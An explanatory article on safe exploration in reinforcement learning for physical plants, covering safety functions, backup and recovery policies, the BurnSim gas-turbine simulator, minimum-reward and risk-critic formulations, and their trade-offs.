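# Safety functions and backup policies for reinforcement learning in physical plants

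## Why a learning controller can damage a plant, and the two components meant to prevent it

Engineers add a safety function and a backup policy to a reinforcement-learning controller so that it can learn on a real plant without damaging it. The safety function estimates how risky an action is before the plant carries it out. The backup policy is a second controller that takes over when the estimated risk is too high, or when the plant has reached conditions for which there are no data, and returns the plant to safe operation. Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, all then at Siemens, proposed the pair in 2008 in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, with gas turbines as their example. The same two components appear under various names in work from 2026.

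### Reinforcement learning, and what already runs the plant

Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which a program learns to control a system by trying actions and observing the results. The *state* is the condition of the plant (temperatures, pressures, concentrations) at a given time step. The program picks an *action* (open a valve further, cut the fuel), and the plant moves to a new state. A number called the *reward* scores each step, for example high for output and low for wasted energy. The usual mathematical model, the Markov decision process, assumes that the next state depends only on the present state, the action and possibly chance. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a reactor at medium temperature. Setting the coolant flow to "high" lowers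 the temperature nine times in ten; otherwise, a disturbance leaves it unchanged.

A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every state. The program looks for the policy with the highest *return*, which is the expected sum of future rewards with later ones discounted, $R=\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 (García and Fernández, 2015, *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*). The *action value* $Q(s,a)$ is the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. With good estimates of $Q$, a controller can simply take the action with the highest value in each state. This controller, which pursues the plant's goal, is the *task policy*.

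The program needs data on untried actions to make good estimates, so it has to explore. In ε-greedy exploration, the standard method, it usually takes the action that looks best, but with a small probability ε it takes a random one.

When a learning controller is added to a plant, the existing control equipment stays in place. Sensors measure the process, and a *basic controller* keeps temperatures, pressures and flows at their setpoints. Bloor and colleagues report that proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controllers dominate this layer. A PID controller computes its correction from the present error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. A layer above the basic controller chooses the setpoints to meet economic objectives. Some plants use model predictive control (MPC), which repeatedly optimises a sequence of actions against a model of the process. The hardware includes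 distributed control systems and programmable logic controllers, and NIST, the US standards institute, covers both in its guide to securing industrial control systems.

Protection is separate from control. An *interlock* is a hard-wired or separately programmed rule that forces a safe action or a shutdown when a measured value reaches a limit. LMU's *OT Security Notes* (2026) list safety instrumented systems, the equipment for emergency shutdown, separately from controllers.

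An ε-greedy learner sometimes takes random actions. A bad one that would only waste computing time in a simulator can overheat a vessel or spoil a batch on production equipment, and García and Fernández note that most exploration methods do not account for how risky an action is. A program can learn to avoid damage from a large negative reward, but because it learns only from examples, it would have to damage something, such as a turbine, first. A milder approach caps the expected penalty for violations. Bloor and colleagues point out that such a cap holds on average over many runs and does not rule out any single violation, whereas process plants typically need their limits to hold at every time step, during learning as well as afterwards.

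The danger continues after training. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, from CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate, lists drifting process models and bypassed safety processes among the risks of AI in plants. These dangers probably help explain why learned controllers remain rare in operating plants. In *DEPLOY-RL*, Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026) blame this rarity on the lack of any principled test of whether a trained policy is safe to deploy. When their own test is inconclusive, they switch the plant to a PID or MPC controller.

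### Fatal, supercritical, critical, safe

Hans and colleagues start from the damage and work backwards. Their definitions come in pairs, for states (or transitions between states) and for actions:

- A transition is *fatal* if its reward is below a set threshold τ. An action is fatal in a given state if it has any chance of producing a fatal transition.
- A state is *supercritical* if no policy, starting there, can guarantee that a fatal transition never follows. An action is supercritical if it has any chance of leading to such a state.
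- A state is *critical* if it is not supercritical but at least one available action is fatal or supercritical. An action is critical if it is neither fatal nor supercritical but may lead to a critical state.
- A state is *safe* if it is neither critical nor supercritical. An action is safe if it is none of the above.

A *safe policy* takes only safe actions in safe states, and from every critical state it reaches a safe state in a finite number of non-fatal steps.

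The supercritical state is the most important because damage is already unavoidable, even though nothing has broken yet and every reading may be far from its limit. A controller that checks only whether the next step is fatal will not avoid such states.

The scheme defines damage only through the reward, so somebody has to choose a reward and a threshold that together cover every kind of damage that matters. If the reward leaves out pressure spikes, the definitions don't count them as damage. A safe state must also carry no chance of damage, however small, so hardly any state would count as safe on a plant with random disturbances of unlimited size. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) avoids this by fixing a tolerated probability ε and counting a state as safe for a given policy if the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state stays below ε.

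Hans and colleagues also set two conditions for a problem to be safely explorable. Safe policies must exist, and exploration must begin in a safe state. The learner controls neither condition, and no safety function will help if the plant has no safe policy or starts in a supercritical state.

### BurnSim: a gas turbine in two numbers

To test their method the group wrote BurnSim, a much simplified gas turbine. At high output a real turbine's combustion chamber can start to hum, and heavy humming damages the machine. BurnSim keeps only the fuel supply $f$, between 0 and 1, and the humming $h$, zero or more. There are three actions, "decrease", "keep" and "increase", which change the fuel by 0.05 or leave it alone. (A change that would take $f$ below 0 or up to 1 has no effect.) The rest is two equations:

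$$h_{t+1}=\max\left(2f_{t+1}h_t,\ \frac{f_{t+1}}{5}\right)$$

$$r_t=4f_{t+1}^2-\left(\frac{h_{t+1}-f_{t+1}/5}{5}\right)^2$$

The threshold τ is −1. In the first equation, each step multiplies the humming by $2f$, so humming grows when the fuel $f$ is above 0.5, shrinks when it is below 0.5, and stays constant at 0.5. In the second, fuel increases the reward and humming reduces it, very slightly at first.

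Take the state $f=0.90$, $h=1.0$. Its reward is about 3.21, which is excellent. Suppose the operator gets nervous anyway and cuts the fuel at every step from here on. The published equations give this:

| Step | Fuel | Humming | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0.90 | 1.00 | 3.21 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 1.70 | 2.80 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 2.72 | 2.30 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 4.08 | 1.63 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 5.71 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 7.43 | −0.44 |
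| 6 | 0.60 | 8.91 | −1.65 |

The sixth step is fatal. No other policy could avoid a fatal step either, so the state is supercritical. A policy that stays above $f=0.5$ multiplies the humming by at least 1.1 at every step, so the reward eventually drops below −1. A policy that comes down to 0.5 has to pass through every fuel level on the way, which multiplies the humming by at least 1.7 × 1.6 × 1.5 × 1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2 × 1.1 ≈ 9.80. It reaches half fuel with humming of at least 9.80, and anything above about 7.17 is fatal there.

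By the same arithmetic, a turbine at $f=0.90$ is recoverable only while its humming is at or below 7.17 / 9.80 ≈ 0.73. The reward at that fuel level doesn't fall below −1 until the humming reaches about 10.5, about fourteen times that limit. An interlock that tripped at the fatal humming level would act too late to save the turbine, unless it could cut fuel faster than BurnSim's 0.05 a step.

The state $f=0.90$, $h=0.50$ is critical because the turbine can still be saved, but only by "decrease". "Keep" raises the humming to 0.90, past the limit of 0.73. "Increase" raises it to 0.95 at a fuel level where the limit is only about 0.41.

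There is a catch with both of these examples, which is that a turbine starting from low fuel can never get into them. In the 2013 patent on the method, Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2013), in *Method for the computer-assisted exploration of states of a technical system*, point out that the dynamics rule out high fuel with low humming. A turbine that climbs from zero fuel by "increase" alone arrives at 0.85 with humming of 0.98, and at 0.90 with 1.76. Here are some states on that climb, classified by the definitions above:

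| Fuel | Humming | Reward | "decrease" | "keep" | "increase" | The state is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 1.00 | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| 0.80 | 0.58 | 2.55 | safe | critical | critical | safe |
| 0.85 | 0.98 | 2.86 | critical | supercritical | supercritical | critical |
| 0.90 | 1.76 | 3.14 | supercritical | supercritical | supercritical | supercritical |

Reward rises with each row of the table, so a learner that seeks higher reward moves from a safe state to a doomed one in two steps. From the state in the last row, cutting fuel at every step still produces a fatal reward of about −1.99 on the fourth step. The patent's example continues one step further, to $f=0.95$ and $h=3.35$, where even an immediate and sustained cut in fuel ends in a reward of −138.45.

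The third row shows what random exploration can do. From there, "decrease" is the only action that saves the turbine, and it remains the only one for five steps in a row. Even if the learner already knows the right action in all five states and takes a random action only one time in ten, each step carries a risk of about 6.7%, because two of the three random choices are supercritical. Over the five steps, the risk from a single visit to $f=0.85$ is about 29%.

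### Propose, score, hand over, return

With the two components in place, control becomes a loop:

1. The task policy (or, early on, an exploration rule) proposes an action for the present state.
2. The safety function scores the risk of that action in that state.
3. If the score is acceptable, the plant carries out the action. If not, the backup policy chooses the action instead.
4. The backup policy stays in charge until the plant is back in known, safe territory, and then the task policy resumes.

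Hans and colleagues also hand control to the backup policy whenever the plant enters a state it has never visited, even if nothing looks wrong. The safety function has no data there, so its scores are unreliable.

The score has to account for more than the next step. Hans and colleagues use the *minimum-reward function*, the lowest reward to expect if the plant takes the action now and follows the backup policy afterwards. They learn it from data that the plant produces during exploration. In BurnSim, if the action is "decrease" at $f=0.90$, $h=1.0$ and the backup policy goes on cutting fuel, the reward on the next step is 2.80, but the minimum along the way is about −2.77. That is well below the threshold, so the safety function should reject the action. It should reject the other two actions as well, which leaves no acceptable choice in that state. The loop therefore protects the plant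 only if it rejects the earlier action that led there. A *false-safe error*, a dangerous action that the safety function rates as acceptable, can put the plant in a state from which no backup policy can save it.

Whether an action is safe, and therefore how it scores, depends on which backup policy would take over after it. Suppose that BurnSim's backup cut fuel only on every second step, starting immediately. By the same equations, the highest fuel level from which it could recover a turbine that has climbed directly from zero would drop from 0.85 to 0.75. The turbine would be unchanged, but the *recoverable set* would shrink. This is the set of states from which a given backup policy reaches a known safe region without breaking a limit on the way.

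Goodall and Belardinelli's rule is similar, but it uses a probability instead of the lowest reward used by Hans and colleagues. It considers what would happen if the plant took the task policy's action now and followed the backup policy afterwards. If the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is below a small limit for that step, the action is allowed; otherwise the backup policy acts. The test is repeated at every step, so the task policy can regain control as soon as it proposes an acceptable action, whereas the 2008 method keeps the backup policy in control until the plant returns to a known state.

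The vocabulary has multiplied since 2008. A *safety critic* is a learned safety function, generally one that estimates the probability of future failure. A *recovery policy* is a backup policy under another name; García and Fernández, for their part, treat it as a "teacher" whom the learner asks for help. The whole mechanism that checks an action and passes, changes or replaces it is a *safety filter* or *shield*, though authors differ on what the mechanism should do with a rejected action. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a shield as a set of allowed actions for each state and substitutes the best allowed one, so it needs no separate backup controller. The filter in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) changes the proposed action as little as it can. (Engineering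 standards use "safety function" in yet another sense, for a protective task such as an emergency shutdown.)

Researchers disagree about where the two components should come from. Hans and colleagues take the safety function from the plant's own data, and the backup policy too if no trustworthy basic controller exists. Others compute both from a model of the plant, much as the BurnSim limits above came from its equations. This gives stronger guarantees as long as the model is right. For example, Goodall and Belardinelli can guarantee safety from the first step of training only in the version of their method that assumes full knowledge of the plant's transition probabilities. Still others rely on interlocks and conventional controllers that engineers build separately from the learner and that override it. Whichever source they choose, operators need to know whether they can trust the risk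 estimate in states the plant has seldom visited, whether the backup policy will bring the plant back to safety, and how much output and learning they give up in exchange.

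## Learning both components from the plant's own data

Hans and colleagues chose the plant's own data because, they argue, engineers can hardly ever write down a safety function in advance. Engineers would have to know how the plant responds to every action in every state, many steps ahead, and for most real plants nobody does. A running plant, however, produces a record of the state, action, reward and next state at every step. They propose starting in a region where operation is safe, learning from the records there how risky the neighbouring actions are, trying the ones that look acceptable, and using the new records to go a little further out.

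A second reason for learning from data is that a learned controller can adapt as the machine wears, as Hans (2014) points out in his doctoral thesis, *Advancing the Applicability of Reinforcement Learning to Autonomous Control*. A risk formula written for a new turbine would stay the same as the turbine aged.

### The minimum-reward function

After each new action, the backup policy takes over and brings the plant back. The program records the lowest reward on the way and stores it with the starting state and the new action. These samples, $(s,a,r_{\min})$, are the training data for the minimum-reward function $R^{\pi}_{\min}(s,a)$, where $\pi$ is the backup policy.

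In BurnSim, the simplified turbine, the group's hand-written backup policy raises the fuel if it is at 0.4 or below and cuts it otherwise. Suppose the turbine has reached $f=0.80$ with humming of 0.58, and the agent tries "increase". The next reward is high, at 2.86. The backup policy then cuts the fuel step by step, but the humming keeps growing until the fuel is nearly down to half, and the reward falls to a minimum of −0.23, which is the value to store. Because this is above the threshold of −1, the safety function should accept the action, even though it takes the turbine into a critical state. Hans and colleagues allow this because they aim only to avoid supercritical states.

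To score an action that the plant has not yet tried in some state, the program finds the ten nearest samples and fits a curved surface to them by least squares:

$$\hat R_{\min}(f,h)=w_1f+w_2h+w_3f^2+w_4h^2+w_5fh+w_6$$

The formula doesn't include the action, so presumably each action gets its own fit. Ten samples are normally enough to determine six weights. If the samples lie too close to a straight line, the program adds more neighbours.

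The fit has an awkward job. As long as exploration goes well, every reward stays at or above −1, so every stored minimum does too. To reject a dangerous action, the function has to predict a value lower than any in its data. BurnSim's equations give these minimum rewards for a turbine that climbs directly from zero fuel, tries "increase" once more at the fuel level shown, and then follows the hand-written backup policy:

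| Fuel before "increase" | Lowest reward afterwards |
|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.64 |
| 0.70 | 0.63 |
| 0.75 | 0.56 |
| 0.80 | −0.23 |
| 0.85 | −10.82 |

The values barely change for three rows and then drop sharply. A quadratic curve through the values at 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80 predicts −1.75 at 0.85, so the safety function would reject the action. A straight line through the values at 0.75 and 0.80 predicts −1.03, which would also lead to rejection, but only just. Both predictions are far from the true value. The group's fit uses ten neighbours in two dimensions, so this comparison is only a rough guide to its behaviour, but it suggests that the shape of the fitted curve matters a good deal. The patent allows local-linear fits as well as quadratic ones.

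Random disturbances would cause another problem, because least squares fits an average. Suppose the agent takes the same action in the same state ten times, and the lowest reward is −0.5 in nine trials and −5 in the tenth. The average is −0.95, so the action passes as safe, although the 2008 definitions rule out any chance of damage. BurnSim contains no randomness, so the experiments could not reveal this problem.

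A minimum-reward sample is valid only for the backup policy that produced it, so changing the policy makes the stored samples obsolete. If the new policy is slower, the old samples make actions look safer than they are. For example, the action that scored −0.23 above would score about −41 with the slower backup that cuts fuel only on every second step. Hans and colleagues kept the backup policy fixed throughout autonomous exploration.

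### An existing controller, or a learned one

Most plants already have a basic controller, and Hans and colleagues would use it as the backup policy provided it acts safely. It helps if the controller steers the plant towards a stationary point, where it can stay without drifting. BurnSim has such points at half fuel. The hand-written policy aims for slightly less and ends up alternating between 0.40 and 0.45, which steadily reduces the humming.

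A real gas turbine has more layers of control. Hans explains that operators traditionally use tables and their own experience to choose a working point, which is how the fuel flow is split at each burner, and that low-level controllers then reach and hold it. The learner replaces the tables but not the low-level controllers. A natural backup policy would be to return to the tables.

If no trustworthy controller exists, the program has to learn the backup policy from recorded transitions. Ordinary reinforcement learning isn't suitable because it maximises the sum of rewards, and high rewards at some steps can outweigh a disastrous one. For example, rewards of 3, 3, 3 and −2 add up to 7, while four rewards of 1 add up to 4, so a return-maximising policy chooses the first run even though it breaks the turbine. In the patent, Hans and colleagues add that even a policy that is optimal and safe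 in theory can become unsafe through errors in generalising to new states.

They therefore changed the Bellman equation, which defines the value of an action through the values of the actions that can follow it. The usual version adds the next reward to the discounted value of the best later action. The altered version takes the smaller of the two, with no discount:

$$Q^*_{\min}(s,a)=\min_{s'}\ \min\left[R^a_{s,s'},\ \max_{a'}Q^*_{\min}(s',a')\right]$$

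Here $R^a_{s,s'}$ is the reward for going from $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$. The outer minimum selects the worst possible next state, and the maximum selects the backup policy's best choice from there on. $Q^*_{\min}$ is therefore the lowest reward the plant can receive if it takes action $a$ now and the backup policy does as well as possible afterwards. In each state the backup policy takes the action with the highest $Q^*_{\min}$. For the two runs above, the lowest rewards are −2 and 1, so the backup policy would choose the steady run.

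### An equation with too many solutions

As the patent acknowledges, the altered equation is flawed because it also holds when every value is minus infinity. It holds, too, when every value equals the same constant at or below the lowest reward, since the smaller of the two terms is then always that constant.

Loops can allow more than one solution for an action's value. In BurnSim at half fuel with humming of 0.10, for example, "keep" earns a reward of 1.00 and leaves the state unchanged. If "keep" were the only action, its value $q$ would have to satisfy $q=\min(1.00,\ q)$, which is true of every number up to 1.00. The correct value is 1.00, the largest of them.

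To fix this, the patent starts the calculation with every value at plus infinity. In the first round each value becomes the reward, because any reward is smaller than infinity. After the second round each value is the lower of the next two rewards under the best choice of actions, after the third it is the lowest of the next three, and so on. The values never rise, and when another round changes nothing, they are the largest solution.

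But a program that learns from recorded data can only update the actions that appear in the records. An action that nobody has tried in a given state would keep its starting value of plus infinity, so a backup policy that takes the highest value would always choose an action whose effects are unknown. The patent therefore sets the values of all untried actions to minus infinity afterwards, so the backup policy never takes them. The maximum inside the equation has to skip untried actions too. Otherwise a single one would make its state look infinitely good and hide any danger beyond it from the states that lead there. Excluding untried actions is safe but restrictive, since the backup policy can only use actions that somebody has already demonstrated.

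The same kind of equation appears in Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory that works out from which states a system can avoid failure. *CrossSafe* (2026) gives it as $V(s)=\min\{h(s),\ \max_a V(f(s,a))\}$, where $f(s,a)$ is the next state and $h$ is a number that turns negative at failure. Learning methods have trouble with it because it is not a *contraction*: repeating the calculation need not bring different starting guesses any closer together. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, put a discount back in. In the notation used here, and for a plant without randomness, their version becomes

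$$Q(s,a)=(1-\gamma)R+\gamma\min\left[R,\ \max_{a'}Q(s',a')\right]$$

with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. *λ-Reachability* (2026) states the two properties that matter. The discounted equation is a contraction with exactly one solution, and that solution approaches the undiscounted value as $\gamma$ approaches 1. For the loop at half fuel it reads $q=(1-\gamma)+\gamma\min(1,q)$, and only $q=1$ satisfies it. The starting guess no longer matters, although untried actions still have no data behind them.

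Discounting has the drawback that distant danger counts for less. For the doomed turbine at $f=0.90$ and $h=1.0$, the lowest reward on the way down is −2.77. With $\gamma=0.99$, the discounted value of "decrease" is −2.55, well below the threshold of −1, so the safety function still rejects the action. With $\gamma=0.9$, the value is −0.91, just above the threshold, so the action would be accepted. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) criticises some discounted formulations for altering the original meaning of reachability, presumably because of effects like this. A designer who uses the discounted value to decide which actions to allow has to take into account how many steps lie between a bad action and the damage when choosing $\gamma$.

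### Exploring one level at a time

With a safety function and a backup policy in place, Hans and colleagues regard safe exploration as essentially solved. They still advise against wandering freely, and add a scheme that widens the explored area gradually. Every state gets a *level*, which roughly counts the exploratory steps between it and the starting region. The patent sets out the procedure:

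1. Start in a safe state and run the backup policy alone, without the safety function, until the plant settles at a stationary point or stays within a small region. All states on the way get level 0.
2. In a state at the current level, pick an action that the plant has not tried there. If there is none, travel to another state at the same level that has one.
3. Score the action. If the score is below the threshold, mark the action as unsafe and let the backup policy take the plant back. Otherwise, carry it out.
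4. If the plant arrives in a new state, give that state the next level up and hand over to the backup policy. New states on the way back keep the level of the state before them, because following the backup policy should not make matters worse. In the simplest version, the backup policy stays in charge until the plant reaches level 0.
5. When every action at the current level is either tried or marked unsafe, go up one level.
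6. Stop when there is nothing left to try, when the plant reaches a maximum level, or when a policy computed from the data is good enough.

The levels limit how far the safety function has to extrapolate. From $f=0.80$, the plant visits 0.85 and then returns rather than climbing straight to 0.90, so the program has a minimum-reward sample for the step to 0.85 before it evaluates the next one. The scheme is weakest at the start, when all the data come from actions the backup policy chose and the program has to estimate the safety of other actions from little relevant data.

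Step 2 requires a way to reach a particular state deliberately, and the group tried two methods. One builds a graph, with states as nodes and executed actions as arrows, and searches it for the shortest path to a state with untried actions. On a plant without randomness, following this path repeats only transitions that the plant has already gone through safely. However, according to the patent, the method is limited to a few thousand states, beyond which the search can complete only a low two-digit number of levels in reasonable time.

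Alternatively, the program can learn the path. It groups similar states into clusters, gives a reward of 1 for reaching a target cluster and 0 otherwise, and solves this small problem by ordinary reinforcement learning, updating the solution as new transitions come in. If the plant hasn't reached a target after a set number of actions, the program ends the attempt. Learned path planning can handle randomness and larger plants, but clustering loses detail. For instance, humming values of 0.1239 and 0.1277 both count as 0.12, and two states in the same cluster may respond differently to the same action.

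### Two runs on BurnSim

Hans and colleagues first tested the hand-written backup policy with graph search. This required them to simplify BurnSim by rounding the humming to the nearest 0.02 after every step, which nobody can do to a real turbine. In a second run, they tested a learned backup policy with learned path planning. They left BurnSim unchanged and rounded only to form clusters.

That backup policy came from a single trajectory of 324 transitions supplied by a "teacher". The program solved the altered Bellman equation for the states on this trajectory. For every other state, it used the action of the nearest state on the trajectory. The resulting policy moves the fuel towards half almost everywhere. It makes some mistakes, such as choosing "increase" at fuel levels between 0.65 and 0.85 with almost no humming, but BurnSim's dynamics rule those states out.

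Neither run produced a fatal transition. To check whether the data were any good, the group used them to compute task policies by two methods. One was dynamic programming, which works backwards through a table of values and here used the nearest known state to fill the gaps. The other was neural fitted Q-iteration, which trains a neural network to predict action values. The table combines the published average rewards with the step counts from the patent:

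| | Hand-written backup, graph search | Learned backup, learned path planning |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration steps | about 52,000 | about 98,000 |
| Average reward, dynamic programming | 1.164 | 1.132 |
| Average reward, neural fitted Q-iteration | 1.166 | 1.166 |

The best possible average is 1.166, so the neural network found the optimal policy from either set of data. BurnSim's equations give an average of 1.00 for holding half fuel with minimal humming, and about 0.73 for running the hand-written backup policy indefinitely. On this toy problem, exploration therefore raised the average by about 60% over the backup policy.

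The run with the learned backup policy covered a smaller area. Hans and colleagues trace this to the teacher, who in many states had shown only one action, which wasn't the best one. The learned policy could only repeat that action there, so it reduced the humming more slowly. Slower recovery meant lower minimum rewards, and the safety function began rejecting actions earlier than necessary. This explanation fits how the method works, but the experiment doesn't isolate the backup policy's effect, because the path planning and the treatment of the humming changed too. According to the patent, the number of steps nearly doubled because of both the backup policy and the clustering.

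The step counts would worry a plant operator more than the differences in reward. If each step took a minute, 52,000 steps would take 36 days and 98,000 would take 68, for a machine with two state variables and three actions. A real turbine has many more variables. Presumably the plant spends much of that time travelling, since it returns towards its starting region after each discovery and then has to go back out. An operator could stop much sooner, as the patent suggests, once the policy was good enough.

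The group listed three open problems: how the clustered version behaves on plants with randomness, how to handle many state variables, and how to estimate the error of the safety function. The last is the most serious for anyone relying on the method, because the local fit gives no indication of how far off its estimate might be. Later work has moved toward estimating this error. *Safe Exploration for Active Learning with Gaussian Processes*, a paper on taking measurements on combustion engines and gas turbines, uses Gaussian processes, which are statistical models that attach an uncertainty to each prediction.

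### Did a trial on a real plant follow?

Hans and colleagues ended the 2008 paper by stating their aim to apply the method to a real plant, but no trial appears to have been published. In his thesis, Hans lists the paper among related work not covered there. He turned instead to making learned policies more reliable. He tested them on simulated benchmarks with random exploration and left more realistic exploration schemes to future research.

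Siemens has put learned controllers on real turbines. According to *Siemens' Maschinenlernen*, a portrait of Volkmar Sterzing and Steffen Udluft, two of the patent's inventors, a system named GT-ACO was in pilot operation on large gas turbines in the USA and South Korea in 2017. It continuously adjusts the fuel valves to reduce emissions and wear. Siemens credits its success to a method that learns from very little data, and does not mention a safety function or level-based exploration. Udluft says a turbine would have had to run for about 100 years to produce the amount of data usually used in reinforcement learning at the time. Siemens Energy's product page *GT Auto Tuner* also describes a control policy that comes from a small amount of recorded data. These turbines show that a policy learned from plant data can run a real machine, but not that the 2008 method can explore one safely.

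Sterzing and Udluft returned to exploration with a different approach in a later patent, *Method for the computerized control and/or regulation of a technical system* (Brummel, Dull and colleagues, 2018). The existing controller computes its normal action, and an exploration rule generates an alternative, often a small variation on it. A simulation model, which may itself be a neural network trained on data, predicts the alternative's effects. The system applies the alternative only if the predicted values, such as combustion chamber vibration or emissions, stay within set thresholds. If no alternative passes, the controller can continue with its normal action. The aim is to explore gently enough that the plant's operation doesn't suffer.

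This removes the need for minimum-reward samples, but the model has to predict far enough ahead. In BurnSim, if a turbine has climbed directly from zero to $f=0.85$, one more "increase" action leads to the first fatal reward only on the fifth step. A model that predicted only four steps would allow the action, unless the engineers had set the humming threshold well below the damaging level.

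## Learning the probability of failure and a recovery policy

A minimum-reward function averages over random outcomes, so it can accept an action that causes damage in one trial out of ten. The program can avoid this problem by recording only whether damage followed, as a 1 or a 0. The average of the ten trials is then 0.1, which estimates the probability of damage, and an engineer can decide whether that probability is acceptable. Much of the recent work on learned safety functions estimates this probability, and usually also learns the backup policy, called a "recovery policy".

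### Risk as the probability of reaching an error state

The definition comes from Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*. They mark certain states as *error states*, where control ends, and define the risk of a state $s$ under a policy $\pi$ as the probability that the policy leads from there to an error state:

$$\rho^{\pi}(s)=P\left(\text{some } s_i \text{ is an error state}\mid s_0=s\right)$$

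Their motivating example is a chemical plant that may explode if the temperature or pressure gets too high. The return measures the plant's yield, and they think it inappropriate to include the harm from an explosion in the same sum, especially when lives are at stake. A large negative reward would teach the controller to avoid explosions in general, but the return wouldn't show how likely an explosion still was. They therefore measure risk separately from return, and look for the policy with the highest return among those whose risk stays below a chosen limit $\omega$.

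Other researchers had measured risk by how much the return varies from run to run. Geibel and Wysotzki found this unsuitable, because a policy that heads for the error states as fast as possible can be just as consistent as one that heads for the goal.

Standard methods for estimating returns can also learn the probability of failure, because it is an expected return. The program records 1 when the plant fails and 0 at every other step. Since control ends at the first failure, the total for a run is 1 if the plant fails and 0 otherwise, and the expected total is the probability of failure.

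Geibel and Wysotzki applied this to a simulated tank that feeds a distillation column and receives a randomly varying inflow. The outflow had to stay close to a set value, while the level and the concentrations could leave their permitted ranges only with a limited probability. Their algorithm gradually increases the weight of the return relative to the risk until the risk exceeds the limit. It produces a single task policy with an acceptable risk, but no backup policy and no check on actions before they are applied.

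### The safety critic and its switching rule

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) uses the same kind of risk estimate to decide which controller acts. It trains a neural network, called the safety critic, to estimate the risk of taking a given action in a given state.

Let $c$ be 1 if the plant is in an error state and 0 if it isn't. If $c=1$, the risk is 1. If $c=0$, the plant can only fail later, so its risk now is the average of the risks it may face at the next step. For example, if an action leads nine times in ten to a state with no risk and otherwise to a state with a risk of 0.5, its own risk is 0.05. A single equation covers both cases, with a discount factor $\gamma$ on the future:

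$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a)=c+(1-c)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q_{\text{risk}}(s',a')\right]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ the next action. For each recorded transition, the program computes the right-hand side from the network's current estimate at $s'$ and adjusts the network to bring the left-hand side closer to it. These updates spread the effect of a failure backwards, from the failed state to the actions that led there.

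With $\gamma=1$ the score would be the plain probability of ever failing. That is suitable for a robot that repeats a short task, but not for a plant that runs for years. Suppose every step carries an unavoidable one-in-a-thousand chance of failure. A plant that never stops is then certain to fail eventually, so every action has a risk of 1 and the critic can't be used to choose between them. With $\gamma=0.99$ the score from this background risk is about 0.09, and with $\gamma=0.9$ it is about 0.009. Discounting also gives the equation a single solution, as it does for the altered Bellman equation.

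The switching rule compares the score of the task policy's action with a threshold $\varepsilon$:

$$a=\begin{cases}a_{\text{task}} & \text{if } Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a_{\text{task}})\le\varepsilon\\[2pt] a_{\text{recovery}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

How early the switch comes depends on $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon$ together. If damage is certain in $n$ steps, the score is $\gamma^n$, and the rule rejects the action only if $\gamma^n$ is greater than $\varepsilon$. The table gives the largest $n$ for which it does:

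| Discount $\gamma$ | Threshold $\varepsilon=0.3$ | Threshold $\varepsilon=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 step | 3 steps |
| 0.7 | 3 steps | 6 steps |
| 0.9 | 11 steps | 21 steps |
| 0.99 | 119 steps | 229 steps |

In BurnSim, taking the "increase" action at a fuel level of 0.85 makes damage to the turbine unavoidable, but the damage occurs only on the fifth step. A rule with discount $\gamma=0.7$ and threshold $\varepsilon=0.3$ gives that action a score of 0.17 and allows it. The rule switches to the recovery policy only when damage is three steps away, which is two steps too late. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 or raising the discount to 0.9 would stop the action in time. These results assume that the critic's scores are exact.

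The threshold $\varepsilon$ is therefore the probability of damage the operator accepts only when $\gamma=1$. With $\gamma=0.9$, a score of 0.2 could come from roughly a one-in-five chance of damage at the next step, or from certain damage about 15 steps away. With $\gamma=1$ and $\varepsilon=0$, the rule would allow no chance of failure, as in the 2008 definitions.

Another difference is that the minimum-reward function assumes a fixed backup policy takes over after the action. Thananjeyan and colleagues instead train their critic on the behaviour of the combined system, in which the task policy and the recovery policy take turns according to the rule. They also keep training both policies, so the quantity the critic estimates changes throughout learning, and old scores can become wrong even if the plant stays the same.

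### Treating unfamiliar states as risky

A safety function can do without failures altogether if it treats unfamiliarity as danger. García and Fernández (2014), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, store a collection of cases, each consisting of a state, the action taken there and an estimate of the state's value. The risk of a new state $s$ depends only on its distance from the nearest stored state:

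$$\varrho(s)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \min_j d(s,s_j)<\theta\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The method starts from an existing controller that is safe but not very good. The program first imitates this controller to build up its cases, then adds small random changes to the actions to find better ones. When the risk function returns 1, the existing controller takes over and returns the system to known states. The method of Hans and colleagues also switches to the backup policy in states it has never visited, but here the safety function uses only the distance from known states.

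García and Fernández tested the method on automatic car parking, balancing a pole, hovering a helicopter and managing a business. The failures to avoid were car crashes, a falling pole, helicopter crashes and bankruptcy.

This function is attractive for a plant because nobody has to supply examples of damage. However, it scores states, not actions, so the warning comes only after the plant has entered the state. On BurnSim's climb from zero fuel, the last state from which the turbine can be saved is only about 0.78 away from the next state, where it is lost. If $\theta$ is 0.8, that next state counts as known. If $\theta$ is smaller than the distance between the two states, the backup policy takes over, but too late to save the turbine.

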